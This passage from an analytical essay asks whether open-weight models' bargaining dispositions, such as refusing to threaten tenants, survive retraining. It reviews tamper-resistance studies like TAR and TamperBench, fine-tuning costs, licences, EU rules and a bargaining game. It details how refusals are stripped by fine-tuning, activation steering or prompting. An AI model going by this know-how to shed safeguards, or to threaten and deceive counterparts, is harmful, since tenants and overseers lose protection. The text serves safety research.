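Measuring during retraining also shows differences that tests before and after would miss. Suppose two letting agents keep a capability of 0.8 throughout. The first refuses to make any threat for 400 steps, then its refusals fall steadily to zero at step 500. The second's refusals fall to zero by step 50. Both start and finish with the same scores, but the first averages 0.72 over the run and the second 0.04.

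Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, came first with a score of 0.358, and an ordinary Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. A Llama 3 model with a defence called TAR came last. The paper gives its score as 0.145 in the ranking but 0.161 in the text. It counted as very safe because it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly on average. Guessing would have got 25%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer, and its average capability was only 0.144. Small differences in the ranking mean little, since each test had just 100 questions.

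A deployer who needs to retrain a model only once may care less about the average than about how long the job takes. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use a measure that answers this more directly:

τ = the smallest t for which L(θ_t) ≤ ε

Here θ_t is the weights after t updates, L is the model's expected error on whatever the deployer wants it to learn, and ε is the largest error the deployer will accept. A strong guarantee has to assume the deployer uses the fastest training method available. If one method takes 5,000 steps and another takes 50, the model's resistance is 50 steps.

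### Training against simulated retraining

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, was an early attempt to raise the curve directly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeatedly simulated an attacker's retraining and adjusted the model so that its safeguard would still work afterwards. The method has five steps:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard. To suppress hazardous knowledge, the researchers scrambled the model's internal activity on hazardous text.
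2. In an inner loop, the developer retrains the model as an attacker might. The simulated attacks in the main experiments lasted 64 steps.
3. The developer measures how well the safeguard works after this retraining.
4. The developer estimates what change to the original weights would have made the safeguard work better after the attack. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of that change through all 64 steps, so TAR uses an approximation that treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.
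5. In an outer loop, the developer combines this change with another that preserves general ability, and updates the original weights. The researchers did this 750 times, sampling new attacks each time.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first term measures resistance to retraining. In it, attack(θ) is the model after simulated retraining, and E is the average over the attacks in the training set. D_TR is a set of examples of what the developer wants to prevent, and L_TR is a loss that is low when the safeguard still works on them. The second term measures the model's ability on a set of ordinary examples, D_retain. The numbers λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each term counts. For biology, the researchers set them to 4 and 1.

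The ability term is

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

where x is a piece of ordinary text and L_LM is the usual loss for predicting it. h_θ(x) is the model's internal activity on that text, and h₀(x) is the same activity before the outer loop began. The squared difference penalises the model for processing ordinary text in a new way.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. Tamirisa and colleagues did best by rewarding uncertainty about the next piece of text, which eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps. Rewarding the model when the attacker's prediction error was high, an obvious choice, worked less well because the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

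They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with 26 kinds of retraining, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on biology questions, where guessing gets 25%, and on general knowledge. LLMU was the best of the rival methods after retraining.

| Model | Biology before retraining | Biology after retraining | General knowledge before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
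| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR was far less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. A refusal to threaten tenants is more like these refusals than like missing biology knowledge, so this weaker result is more relevant to bargaining.

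### What later tests found

The biology result did not last long either. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks five times each, with some random variation between runs. For all three attacks, the most successful run brought accuracy back above 60%. Tamirisa and colleagues' published figures were within the range of these results, so they had reported them correctly but had missed how much the outcome varied. A deployer can run the training several times and keep the best version, so the developer has to plan for the most successful run, not the average one.

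Modest changes to the training setup made recovery more reliable. Retraining on harmless biology text could also restore much of the missing accuracy, which suggests that the knowledge had never left the model. Qi and colleagues found that TAR worked partly by making the first few updates of an attack unstable. They quote an early claim that TAR withstood 5,000 steps, but a later version of the paper by Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that it withstood hundreds of steps.

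The defence also damaged the model. Tamirisa and colleagues released one version, then found that biology text had slipped into the examples meant to preserve the model's abilities. In that version, putting the test questions into the model's normal chat format was enough to raise its accuracy from about 25% to over 45%. A second version, trained on cleaner examples, did not have this weakness, but it often answered questions as basic as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish.

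The second version's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also answered more harmful requests on other subjects, up from 4.3% to 18.8% on one test. A developer who used this method to harden a letting agent's refusal to make threats might find that the agent had become worse at arithmetic and more willing to lie.

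Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims as safe makers do. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They also distinguish determined attackers from ordinary users who remove a safeguard by accident. A defence that fails against determined attackers may still help prevent accidental removal.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR. For each combination of model and method, the researchers ran 40 trials to find effective settings. They then took the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model answered harmful requests and how specific and convincing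 its answers were.

Every model was vulnerable to at least one tampering method, with a worst score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered Llama 3's worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering, the defended model scored only 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Some of that loss was due to incorrectly formatted answers, but most was due to wrong answers.

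The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves. None reliably withstood a full-strength attack. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left them easy to tamper with.

Post-training, the stage in which developers usually set a model's dispositions, didn't consistently add resistance to tampering. Among the Qwen3 models, the post-trained versions were somewhat less harmful after tampering than the base versions. Among the Llama 3 models, the post-trained versions were more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

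Larger models were no better at resisting retraining in preliminary tests. After one kind of retraining, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 for harmfulness, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. The larger of two Qwen3 models also scored higher, though by a smaller margin, and under another method the two scored almost the same. This is some evidence against the hope that larger models' dispositions would be harder to change, although the tests measured only refusals.

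Resistance to retraining doesn't help if a deployer can get the same result without retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that manipulating either the prompts or the internal activity of three open-weight models, without changing their weights, substantially increased harmful answers. One of the models had gone through safety-focused pretraining, and another had a safeguard meant to make it self-destruct under harmful retraining. The control vectors that Cook and colleagues used to change how models divide money also work on internal activity, so a deployer might be able to shift a bargaining disposition this way without retraining.

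### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

Most of these defences try to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop the model from learning it at all. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents about biology with possible military uses. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, the researchers ran some of the flagged documents through a small language model and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

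The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on the hazardous biology. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about that biology, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison did. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid a defence that disrupted the model's internal activity.

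Filtering protects only when a model has to rely on its own knowledge. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding the disrupting defence stopped this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them a helpful passage.

The ten thousand steps of retraining also took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues are less sure how much of a barrier this is.

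Getting data would not be an obstacle to retraining a model's bargaining behaviour. The property company already has its transcripts, and Liu and colleagues trained their hard-bargaining buyer using only a score based on the price.

Rosati and colleagues have since questioned whether filtering caused these models' resistance. They retrained the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one on biology questions for 293 updates. The filtered model learned more slowly, as expected. They then rewrote some of its weights in an equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged but affected how quickly it learned.

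| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, with weights rewritten to slow learning | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewriting removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and more than half of it on new ones. A similar change slowed the unfiltered model. In a typical run, it took 225 updates to first reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 150 for the filtered model, although the unfiltered model's final accuracy on them was slightly higher. A developer could therefore produce similar apparent resistance without removing any data. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

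That may go too far. They ran each test only three times, and the results varied by several points, so the remaining gap on new questions could be due to chance. Their test was also much shorter than the original and used questions instead of scientific text. But they also use a simple mathematical model to prove more generally that a model can contain no information about the right answers and still learn them in a single update. So a developer who shows that a model doesn't know something has not shown that it would be slow to learn it.

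### Knowledge, refusal and choice

A developer might want three different kinds of property to survive retraining, and each gives the deployer a different amount of work.

| Property | What the released model can do | What retraining has to change | Durability in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent knowledge | It lacks the facts | Teach the facts | Up to 10,000 steps in one study, though later work disputes the cause |
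| Refusal | It can do the task but declines | Stop it declining | Dozens of steps for ordinary methods, several hundred for the best |
| Choice among actions | It can do either and prefers one | Change how often it does each | No direct test on a disposition built to last |

The figures for refusal come from Casper and colleagues, who count only independent tests of a defence. Inventors often report that their defences withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The figures also cover methods meant to make a model unlearn what it knows, so suppressed knowledge seems about as fragile as refusal.

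Filtering doesn't seem to help with the second and third properties. Casper and colleagues find that it gives more durable protection when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues retrained some models that another group had pretrained on data filtered for harmful content, and found them no more consistently resistant than unfiltered ones. They suspect that the difference depends on how precise the missing material is. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that has missed them can't work it out, whereas a model needs no such facts to be rude. They list following a particular set of principles among the tendencies that filtering may not control, and a preference for equal splits fits that description.

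Retraining also has to change a model less to reverse a preference than to overcome a firm refusal. Suppose a model acting as a letting agent holds out for the full rent in 30% of negotiations and offers a discount in the rest. If p is the probability of holding out, the model's internal preference for doing so is roughly the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Going from 30% to 70% raises this by 1.7. If the model makes an unlawful threat in only one negotiation in a million, getting it to do so in half of them requires raising the log-odds of a threat by 13.8. The second change is larger, though the number of training steps needn't grow in proportion.

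The difference matters most if the company trains the agent on price alone, because reinforcement fine-tuning strengthens only what a model already does at least occasionally. In 10,000 practice negotiations, the agent would hold out about 3,000 times, which is plenty to reward, but it would most likely never make a threat. A developer could therefore make a refusal to threaten fairly robust against a deployer who rewards profit without asking for threats. This protection would disappear if the deployer supplied examples of threats, the kind of retraining that defeated refusals in the tests by Hossain and colleagues.

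### Why bargaining is a difficult case

A developer can't filter hard bargaining out of the training data without also making the model a poor negotiator. To represent a tenant well, an agent has to recognise a lowball offer, doubt a suspicious deadline and understand why somebody might walk away. A blocklist with terms such as "final offer" would remove contracts, labour history and advice for tenants. A model that had never read about extortion might also be more vulnerable to it. Even if filtering worked, the property company could put a negotiation manual in the prompt, just as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage to read.

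TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, needs one set of examples that the model should resist learning from and another that it should still handle well. The researchers had trouble separating the two sets for biology, and the second version of their model lost the ability to answer basic questions. For bargaining, the same conversation could belong in both sets. If a developer made its model resist training on the property company's transcripts, the model would probably also resist training by a tenants' association that wanted a firmer negotiator of its own.

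This second argument is strong for toughness but much weaker for threats. A developer could take the scenarios needed to audit bargaining, in which an agent gains by threatening to expose or injure someone, and simulate deployers who reward such threats. The examples to preserve would include lawful warnings, such as a tenant's promise to go to court over a deposit. The developer could treat false claims about rival tenants like threats.

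So a clearly harmful dataset could exist for the narrow constraints that are easiest to justify. The developer would then have the usual problem of making refusals survive retraining. TAR made them only slightly more durable, even in the paper that introduced it.

The risk of damaging a model's general ability also does less to deter people from retraining how it bargains. Retraining a model to answer harmful requests can make it less capable, and Hossain and colleagues found that some attacks removed most of a model's general knowledge when the attacker didn't guard against this. Training a model to earn more in negotiations can instead make it more skilled, as it did for Liu and colleagues' buyer. A developer could try to build a model that breaks down under any retraining, but then a company couldn't retrain it even to write brisker emails.

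For these reasons, a preference for fair splits is probably the hardest of these properties to protect, and a refusal to make unlawful threats is about as hard to protect as any other refusal. This ranking is an inference, because the tamper-resistance studies described here measured hazardous knowledge or answers to harmful requests, and none tested whether a bargaining disposition survives retraining. The closest evidence comes from work with other aims, such as the study in which fine-tuning on 400 examples stopped GPT-4o from returning cooperation.

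Existing measures would need some changes to work for such a test. If Safety(t) became the share of negotiations in which the agent still offers a fair split, Capability(t) couldn't be the profit it earns, because profit might rise as fairness fell. The product of the two could then stay level while the disposition to offer fair splits disappeared. A better measure of capability would be whether the agent closes deals that both sides can afford, stays within its budget and calculates correctly, because an agent can do all of these whether it is generous or tough.

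When a developer trains the disposition might affect how well it resists retraining. Casper and colleagues suggest that running tamper-resistance methods for longer, or during pretraining, could make them more effective. In a small experiment, Rosati and colleagues moved a block of training on one task to different places in a longer sequence. The later the block came, the faster the model tended to recover the task afterwards. If bargaining worked the same way, hard-bargaining habits learned early in pretraining would return more slowly when a lot of other training followed them. However, the model had only 160 million parameters, and the tasks were sorting news articles and writing short descriptions.

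Developers have a better chance of protecting a disposition against accidental changes. Hossain and colleagues weakened their attack by using fewer steps and mostly harmless examples. After they tuned a defence called Booster for that attack, it cut the harmfulness of one Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama 3 model, the drop was only from 0.56 to 0.41. Another defence, CRL, reduced average harm after ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it did nothing against malicious retraining. If a similar method worked for bargaining, the company that trained its model to write brisker emails might preserve the model's original bargaining behaviour without having to test for unintended changes.

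## The argument that open-weight release leaves only a default

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no reliable way to stop other people from retraining it. This is one step in a broader argument that open-weight release turns any bargaining disposition into a default. The argument has five premises:

1. The weights hold the disposition.
2. Anyone who has the weights can retrain them without the developer seeing it.
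3. Retraining costs little and leaves the model's negotiating skill intact.
4. No known method prevents it.
5. The developer can't recall the weights.

If all five are true, the disposition lasts only where deployers leave it alone.

### Rules that a service enforces

Anything the developer trained into the model is in the weights, but a model's good conduct can also come from the service around it. Suppose a provider filters out any message from its letting agents that threatens a tenant. Tenants never see any threats the model writes. Once the developer publishes the weights, a deployer can run the model without the filter, and the threats get through with no retraining. Conduct that depends on a filter is easier to lose than a trained disposition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to such external safeguards in explaining why the risks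 of open-weight models are "fundamentally challenging" to manage.

Many deployers of open models, however, never handle the weights. They send requests over the internet to a hosting company that they pay to run the model. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A host could run the same filter as a closed provider, and it could refuse to attach a customer's adapter. But several hosts often offer the same weights. For example, Together AI and Thinking Machines both sell fine-tuning of Kimi K2.6, so a property company that disliked one host's rules could take its transcripts to the other.

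A rental website where the negotiations take place is in a stronger position than a host because it could block threats from every agent that used it, whatever model the agent ran on. Tenants would then have some protection even from a retrained agent, at least until the conversation moved to email.

Hosts also make retraining less private than the argument assumes. A company that trains through a host has to send the host its data, even though, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes, people can use and modify open-weight models without oversight or control by the original developer. If the company wants more privacy, it can rent a bare chip and run its own training program. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, puts the rent for a chip that can train a small model at $1.30 an hour.

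### What retraining costs

If each of the property company's 500 transcripts is about 2,000 tokens long and the model trains on them three times, the total is about 3 million tokens. The table shows the cost of supervised fine-tuning on that many tokens at the rates in Together AI's *Pricing* at the end of November 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Minimum charge | Cost of this job |
|---|---|---|---|
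| Qwen3.5 9B | $0.34 | $4 | $4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | $2.50 | $6 | $7.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | $7 | $20 | $21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $15 | $60 | $60 |
| GLM-5.2 | $40 | $60 | $120 |

Other services charge less for some of these models. In July, Tinker, the fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, raised its price for Kimi K2.6 to $4.84 per million tokens, still about a third of Together AI's rate.

Training on a score costs more per example because the model has to generate practice negotiations as well as learn from them. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* lists a cost of about $65 for a small reinforcement run on Kimi K3, which has roughly 2.8 trillion parameters. The run has about 20 steps and takes 30 to 60 minutes.

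Fireworks AI sells this service and demonstrated it on two simple games. In one, the model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target and got partial credit for coming close. It learned to do this almost perfectly within about ten steps. In the other, it had to cross a grid without falling into a hole and got credit only for reaching the far side, so it took longer to start improving. A sale price gives graded feedback, as the number game does, so bargaining should be easier to train than a task the model either passes or fails.

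Twenty steps might not be enough, though, since Liu and colleagues' buyer kept making excessively low offers until about its 20th round of training. A run five times as long would cost about $325 at Fireworks AI's rate.

The company's staff would probably cost more than the training, because they would have to define the score, simulate the tenants and test the result. In Mozilla's survey, 18% of 1,411 developers named the difficulty of fine-tuning or customising open models as a challenge, and 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing.

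Running a customised model can be expensive too. Together AI charges $5.49 an hour, or about $4,000 a month, for one dedicated H100, a common AI chip, and the largest models need several. Fireworks AI offers a cheaper arrangement, keeping one copy of the original model in memory and attaching many customers' adapters to it. Where no host offers this, somebody letting a single flat would hardly pay for a retrained version of a large model, so the original model's disposition might constrain that person after all. The property company could spread the same cost over thousands of tenancies.

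Retraining is less certain to preserve the model's skill. Liu and colleagues' buyer became more skilled, but the self-interested GPT-4o began turning down profitable offers. Fireworks AI recommends training an adapter to change a model's behaviour, style or objective, and training the full model for a new language or domain. Making a competent negotiator tougher is a change of behaviour, so an adapter should be enough, provided the company tests the agent for side effects.

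### Prevention and recall

The premise that no known method prevents retraining is the one new research could most easily overturn. For now, the tests of durability support it, and in August 2026 the Singapore Consensus still treated tamper resistance as a research goal. If a new method raised the cost of removing a model's refusal to threaten from $60 to $600,000, that refusal would constrain almost every landlord, even though the weights were public and nobody could recall them.

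*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button", because anyone can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and March 2026 with the developer's safeguards deliberately removed. It also found that copies remain available after the original disappears.

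A host can still withdraw a model from its own service. In June 2026 Thinking Machines retired every model that Tinker had launched with, including the Llama 3 family and two Qwen3 models. This is an inconvenience for Tinker's customers, but they can export what they have trained, as an adapter or a complete model, and run it elsewhere. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI cannot export the resulting model.

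Newer models might displace an old one without anyone withdrawing it. The evidence on how quickly this happens is mixed. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also suggests that US-made models stay relatively popular long after release. However, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, explain that many downloads of older models come from outdated automatic software that fetches them repeatedly without any meaningful use, so they count only downloads of models less than a year old. A company choosing a negotiating agent today would probably look at recent models.

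Displacement by newer models limits how long both a developer's trained disposition and a deployer's override of it matter. When the property company moves to a new model, it starts again from the default disposition that model's developer trained. The company still has its transcripts, so it can override the new default for about another $60, and it can repeat the process with later releases.

### How many deployers change anything

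A default can last a long time if few people bother to change it. People often keep the ringtone their phone came with, and a landlord who downloads a model to answer tenants' emails may never think about how it bargains. If most deployers are like this, calling a disposition "only a default" understates how long it may last.

The raw number of modified models makes this look doubtful. Hugging Face had more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025, and it says its users increasingly make derivatives, such as fine-tuned models and adapters, instead of only using existing ones (Hugging Face, 2026). A later report by the company, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

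Many derivatives, however, don't involve any retraining. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The IBM language model at the root of one tree had 18 direct derivatives, but only five were fine-tunes. The other 13 were quantized copies, which store the weights with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Quantizing a model may change its behaviour slightly, but the person doing it usually wants it to stay the same.

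Longpre and colleagues found a similar mix in what people download. In 2025, quantized models made up about 12% of the downloads they examined in detail, and models fine-tuned with adapters or other methods that need little compute made up about 9%. Those figures include image and speech models. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models together accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, so much of the work of adapting open models is making them run efficiently.

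Most derivatives also have few users. *PTMPicker*, a 2025 study of how programmers choose models, counted 253,561 models on Hugging Face with some documentation, of which 87,022 (34%) had no downloads in the previous month. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads in 2026.

These figures support the view that most people use open models roughly as they find them, but they don't show how many deployers override a bargaining disposition. They don't measure how derivatives bargain, and a company that trained a tougher letting agent for its own use would have no reason to publish it. Public derivatives could be mostly harmless repackaging while the overrides that affect tenants stay on private servers.

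Counting deployers is also the wrong way to measure the effect on counterparts. A tenant cares about the chance that the agent across the table has been changed, which is

share of negotiations with an override = Σ nᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of negotiations that deployer i conducts, and rᵢ is 1 if that deployer has overridden the disposition and 0 if not. Suppose a city has 990 small landlords who each let five flats a year and ten companies that each let 2,000. If only the ten companies retrain their agents, 99% of deployers have kept the default. But the companies conduct 20,000 of the 24,950 negotiations, so about 80% of tenants face a retrained agent.

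Large companies are the most likely to retrain, since they have the transcripts and the staff, and they negotiate often enough for a small gain on each deal to pay for the work. The default would then survive mainly among people who negotiate rarely. It could still greatly benefit the tenants of landlords in that group, and a few developers could set the default for most of the group. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* leaves out derivatives with five downloads or fewer and finds that a growing share of the rest are based on models from five organisations: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. If Qwen's developers trained it never to make unlawful threats, somebody who fine-tuned it to write better Portuguese would probably pass that refusal on without knowing about it, unless the fine-tuning happened to weaken it.

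### What licences forbid

A licence could discourage overrides even after the developer releases the weights, but the most common open licences aren't written to do so. According to Laufer and colleagues, permissive licences, especially Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up over 60% of the licences reported for models on Hugging Face. Özcan and colleagues explain that such standard open-source licences deal mainly with copyright and redistribution and don't restrict specific applications. The property company can therefore train an Apache-licensed model to refuse every discount without breaching any term.

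A licence that restricted bargaining, for example by banning aggressive negotiators from using the model, would probably not qualify as open source. The standard definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, rules out licences that discriminate against people, groups or fields of endeavour.

Some developers attach an acceptable-use policy instead. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models with such a policy accounted for about 10% of downloads in 2025. A policy could forbid threats or invented rivals, and a large company with a reputation to protect might obey it, but enforcing it against anyone else is hard. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military projects even though their licence prohibited military use. If a developer can't prevent that, it is unlikely to discover that a letting agent in another country is using its model to lie about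 rival tenants.

Licence terms can also disappear as models pass from one person to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than the models they are based on, sometimes departing from the original terms. In model family trees, for instance, the Llama 3 licence tends to come before Apache 2.0. A landlord who downloads a derivative with an Apache label may never learn of the original developer's prohibitions.

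### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. If retraining a model made the property company a provider, regulators would at least know that the model had changed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

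Kimi K2.5 shows how far an ordinary fine-tune is from that line. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and a third of that is about 1.9 × 10²⁴. A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the family, used 32 billion parameters for each token. If K2.5 uses the same number, training it on the company's 3 million tokens takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is over 3 million times too few to make the company a provider. To reach the line, it would need around 10 trillion tokens. At Together AI's rate for Kimi K2.6, that would cost about $150 million.

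Someone who modifies a model may not know how much computing was used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that the guidelines then use fixed figures of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risks and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The lower figure is still almost 60,000 times the computing that the company's job would use.

The one-third figure is meant to indicate a significant change in a model's capabilities or risks, but it is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions have quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them on data sets that weren't particularly large. In one experiment, 400 examples were enough to stop GPT-4o from returning cooperation. The test suits a regulator who worries about new capabilities and doesn't want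 to burden every business that adapts a model. To detect a change in bargaining, it would need a different basis, such as a comparison of the model's behaviour before and after training.

Even a modifier that crossed the threshold would have to document only its changes and the new training data. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* adds that a company that makes a modest fine-tune and sells the result under its own brand is still the provider of an AI system and has separate duties under the Act. But none of the general-purpose model duties the Commission lists requires a provider to preserve a model's bargaining behaviour or to tell counterparts that it has changed.

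Other laws apply however much computing a fine-tune used. If the property company's agent extorts money from a tenant or defrauds one, the company can't defend itself by saying that its fine-tune was small. Ordinary law may therefore deter deployers from the worst conduct more than any licence or AI regulation does, though it leaves them free to bargain hard.

### What open weights make possible

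Open weights let a landlord remove a good disposition from a model, but they also let other people check the model for harmful behaviour. Casper and colleagues, who mainly worry about the risks of open-weight models, observe that such models allow more open research and testing. A tenants' association could download the model a landlord uses and run hundreds of rent negotiations with it without the developer's permission. It could also examine the model's internal activity, which outsiders normally can't do with a closed model.

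The association could establish how the published model behaves but might struggle to find out why, because developers rarely release everything that went into training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the share of downloads that went to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. The association also couldn't rule out that the landlord had changed the model after downloading it.

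Deployers can also use open weights to install better dispositions. With an open model, Oesterheld and colleagues could have written their own loss function for the surrogate goal, which OpenAI's service didn't allow, and kept the result for as long as they liked.

Some dispositions deserve to be overridden. A tenant whose agent inherits GPT-4o's generosity might agree to a rent increase that a human negotiator would have resisted. If a tenants' association can train a firmer agent for a few dollars, its members no longer depend on a developer's view of how much they should concede. The Singapore Consensus lists decentralising power as one benefit of open-weight models. This benefit applies directly to bargaining, because each side has an interest in choosing its own representative.

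### Closed models and how far open ones trail them

Keeping the weights private doesn't fully turn a disposition into a constraint, because a deployer can still redirect a closed model with a prompt, and probably more easily as models get better at following instructions. A closed provider can more reliably protect a refusal that it trains the model to maintain against instructions and backs up with monitoring.

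A deployer that runs into such a refusal can switch to an open model, but how much it loses by switching depends partly on how much worse the open model is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the current best open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index of general ability, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model from a US company, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A business that avoids Chinese models for legal or security reasons therefore gives up about six months of progress instead of three.

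Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Its *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, so the private benchmarks may better indicate how a model would handle an unfamiliar negotiation.

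None of these estimates measures bargaining. The closest evidence on what a weaker model costs its owner comes from Project Deal, where the two Claude models' results differed by a few dollars per item. Mozilla reports that closed models lead most clearly in professional knowledge work, which includes some of the skills needed to negotiate large contracts. Renting out a flat is simpler, and a model from three months ago may do it just as well. The property company could check by having a retrained Kimi and an unmodified Claude negotiate with the same few hundred simulated tenants.

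## When overriding pays and what counterparts can rely on

A test against simulated tenants would show the property company how a tougher agent does against people who bargain like the simulated ones. But real tenants may have their own agents, and some may have made those agents tougher too. The company's gain from an override therefore depends on how many other deployers have done the same.

### A game over 100 units

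Suppose two agents meet to divide a gain of 100 units. Two default agents, which still have the developer's disposition, split it 50–50. If an overridden agent meets a default agent, the overridden agent insists on 70 and the default agent accepts 30. Two overridden agents both insist on 70, so they reach no deal and get nothing.

Let p be the share of agents that deployers have overridden, and suppose agents meet at random. Average earnings per meeting are then

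default agent: 50(1 − p) + 30p = 50 − 20p

overridden agent: 70(1 − p)

The first deployer to override earns 70 instead of 50. Each further override makes it more likely that two stubborn agents meet, and the advantage disappears when p reaches 0.4. Both kinds of agent then earn 42, so no deployer gains by switching. If p rose above 0.4, overridden agents would earn less than default ones, and some deployers would switch back.

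At p = 0.4, 16% of meetings (0.4 × 0.4) fail. Everyone averages 42, instead of the 50 they would have earned if nobody had overridden anything.

Bigger demands make this worse, as long as default agents still accept what is left. If overridden agents insisted on 60, overriding would be advantageous until p reached 0.2, at which point 4% of meetings would fail. If they insisted on 90, it would be advantageous until p reached 0.8, at which point 64% of meetings would fail and everyone would average 18.

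A developer could therefore discourage overrides by training the default agent to refuse lopsided deals. If default agents rejected offers of 30 at least two times in seven, even the first override would earn no more than 50 on average. But each refusal loses the default agent's client 30 units, so a deployer who considers only the current negotiation would want to remove this behaviour too.

### Limits on who can retrain

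Now suppose that screening, cost or tamper resistance stops some deployers from retraining their agents.

| Deployers able to retrain | Agents overridden | Meetings that fail | Default agent earns | Overridden agent earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50 | – | 50 |
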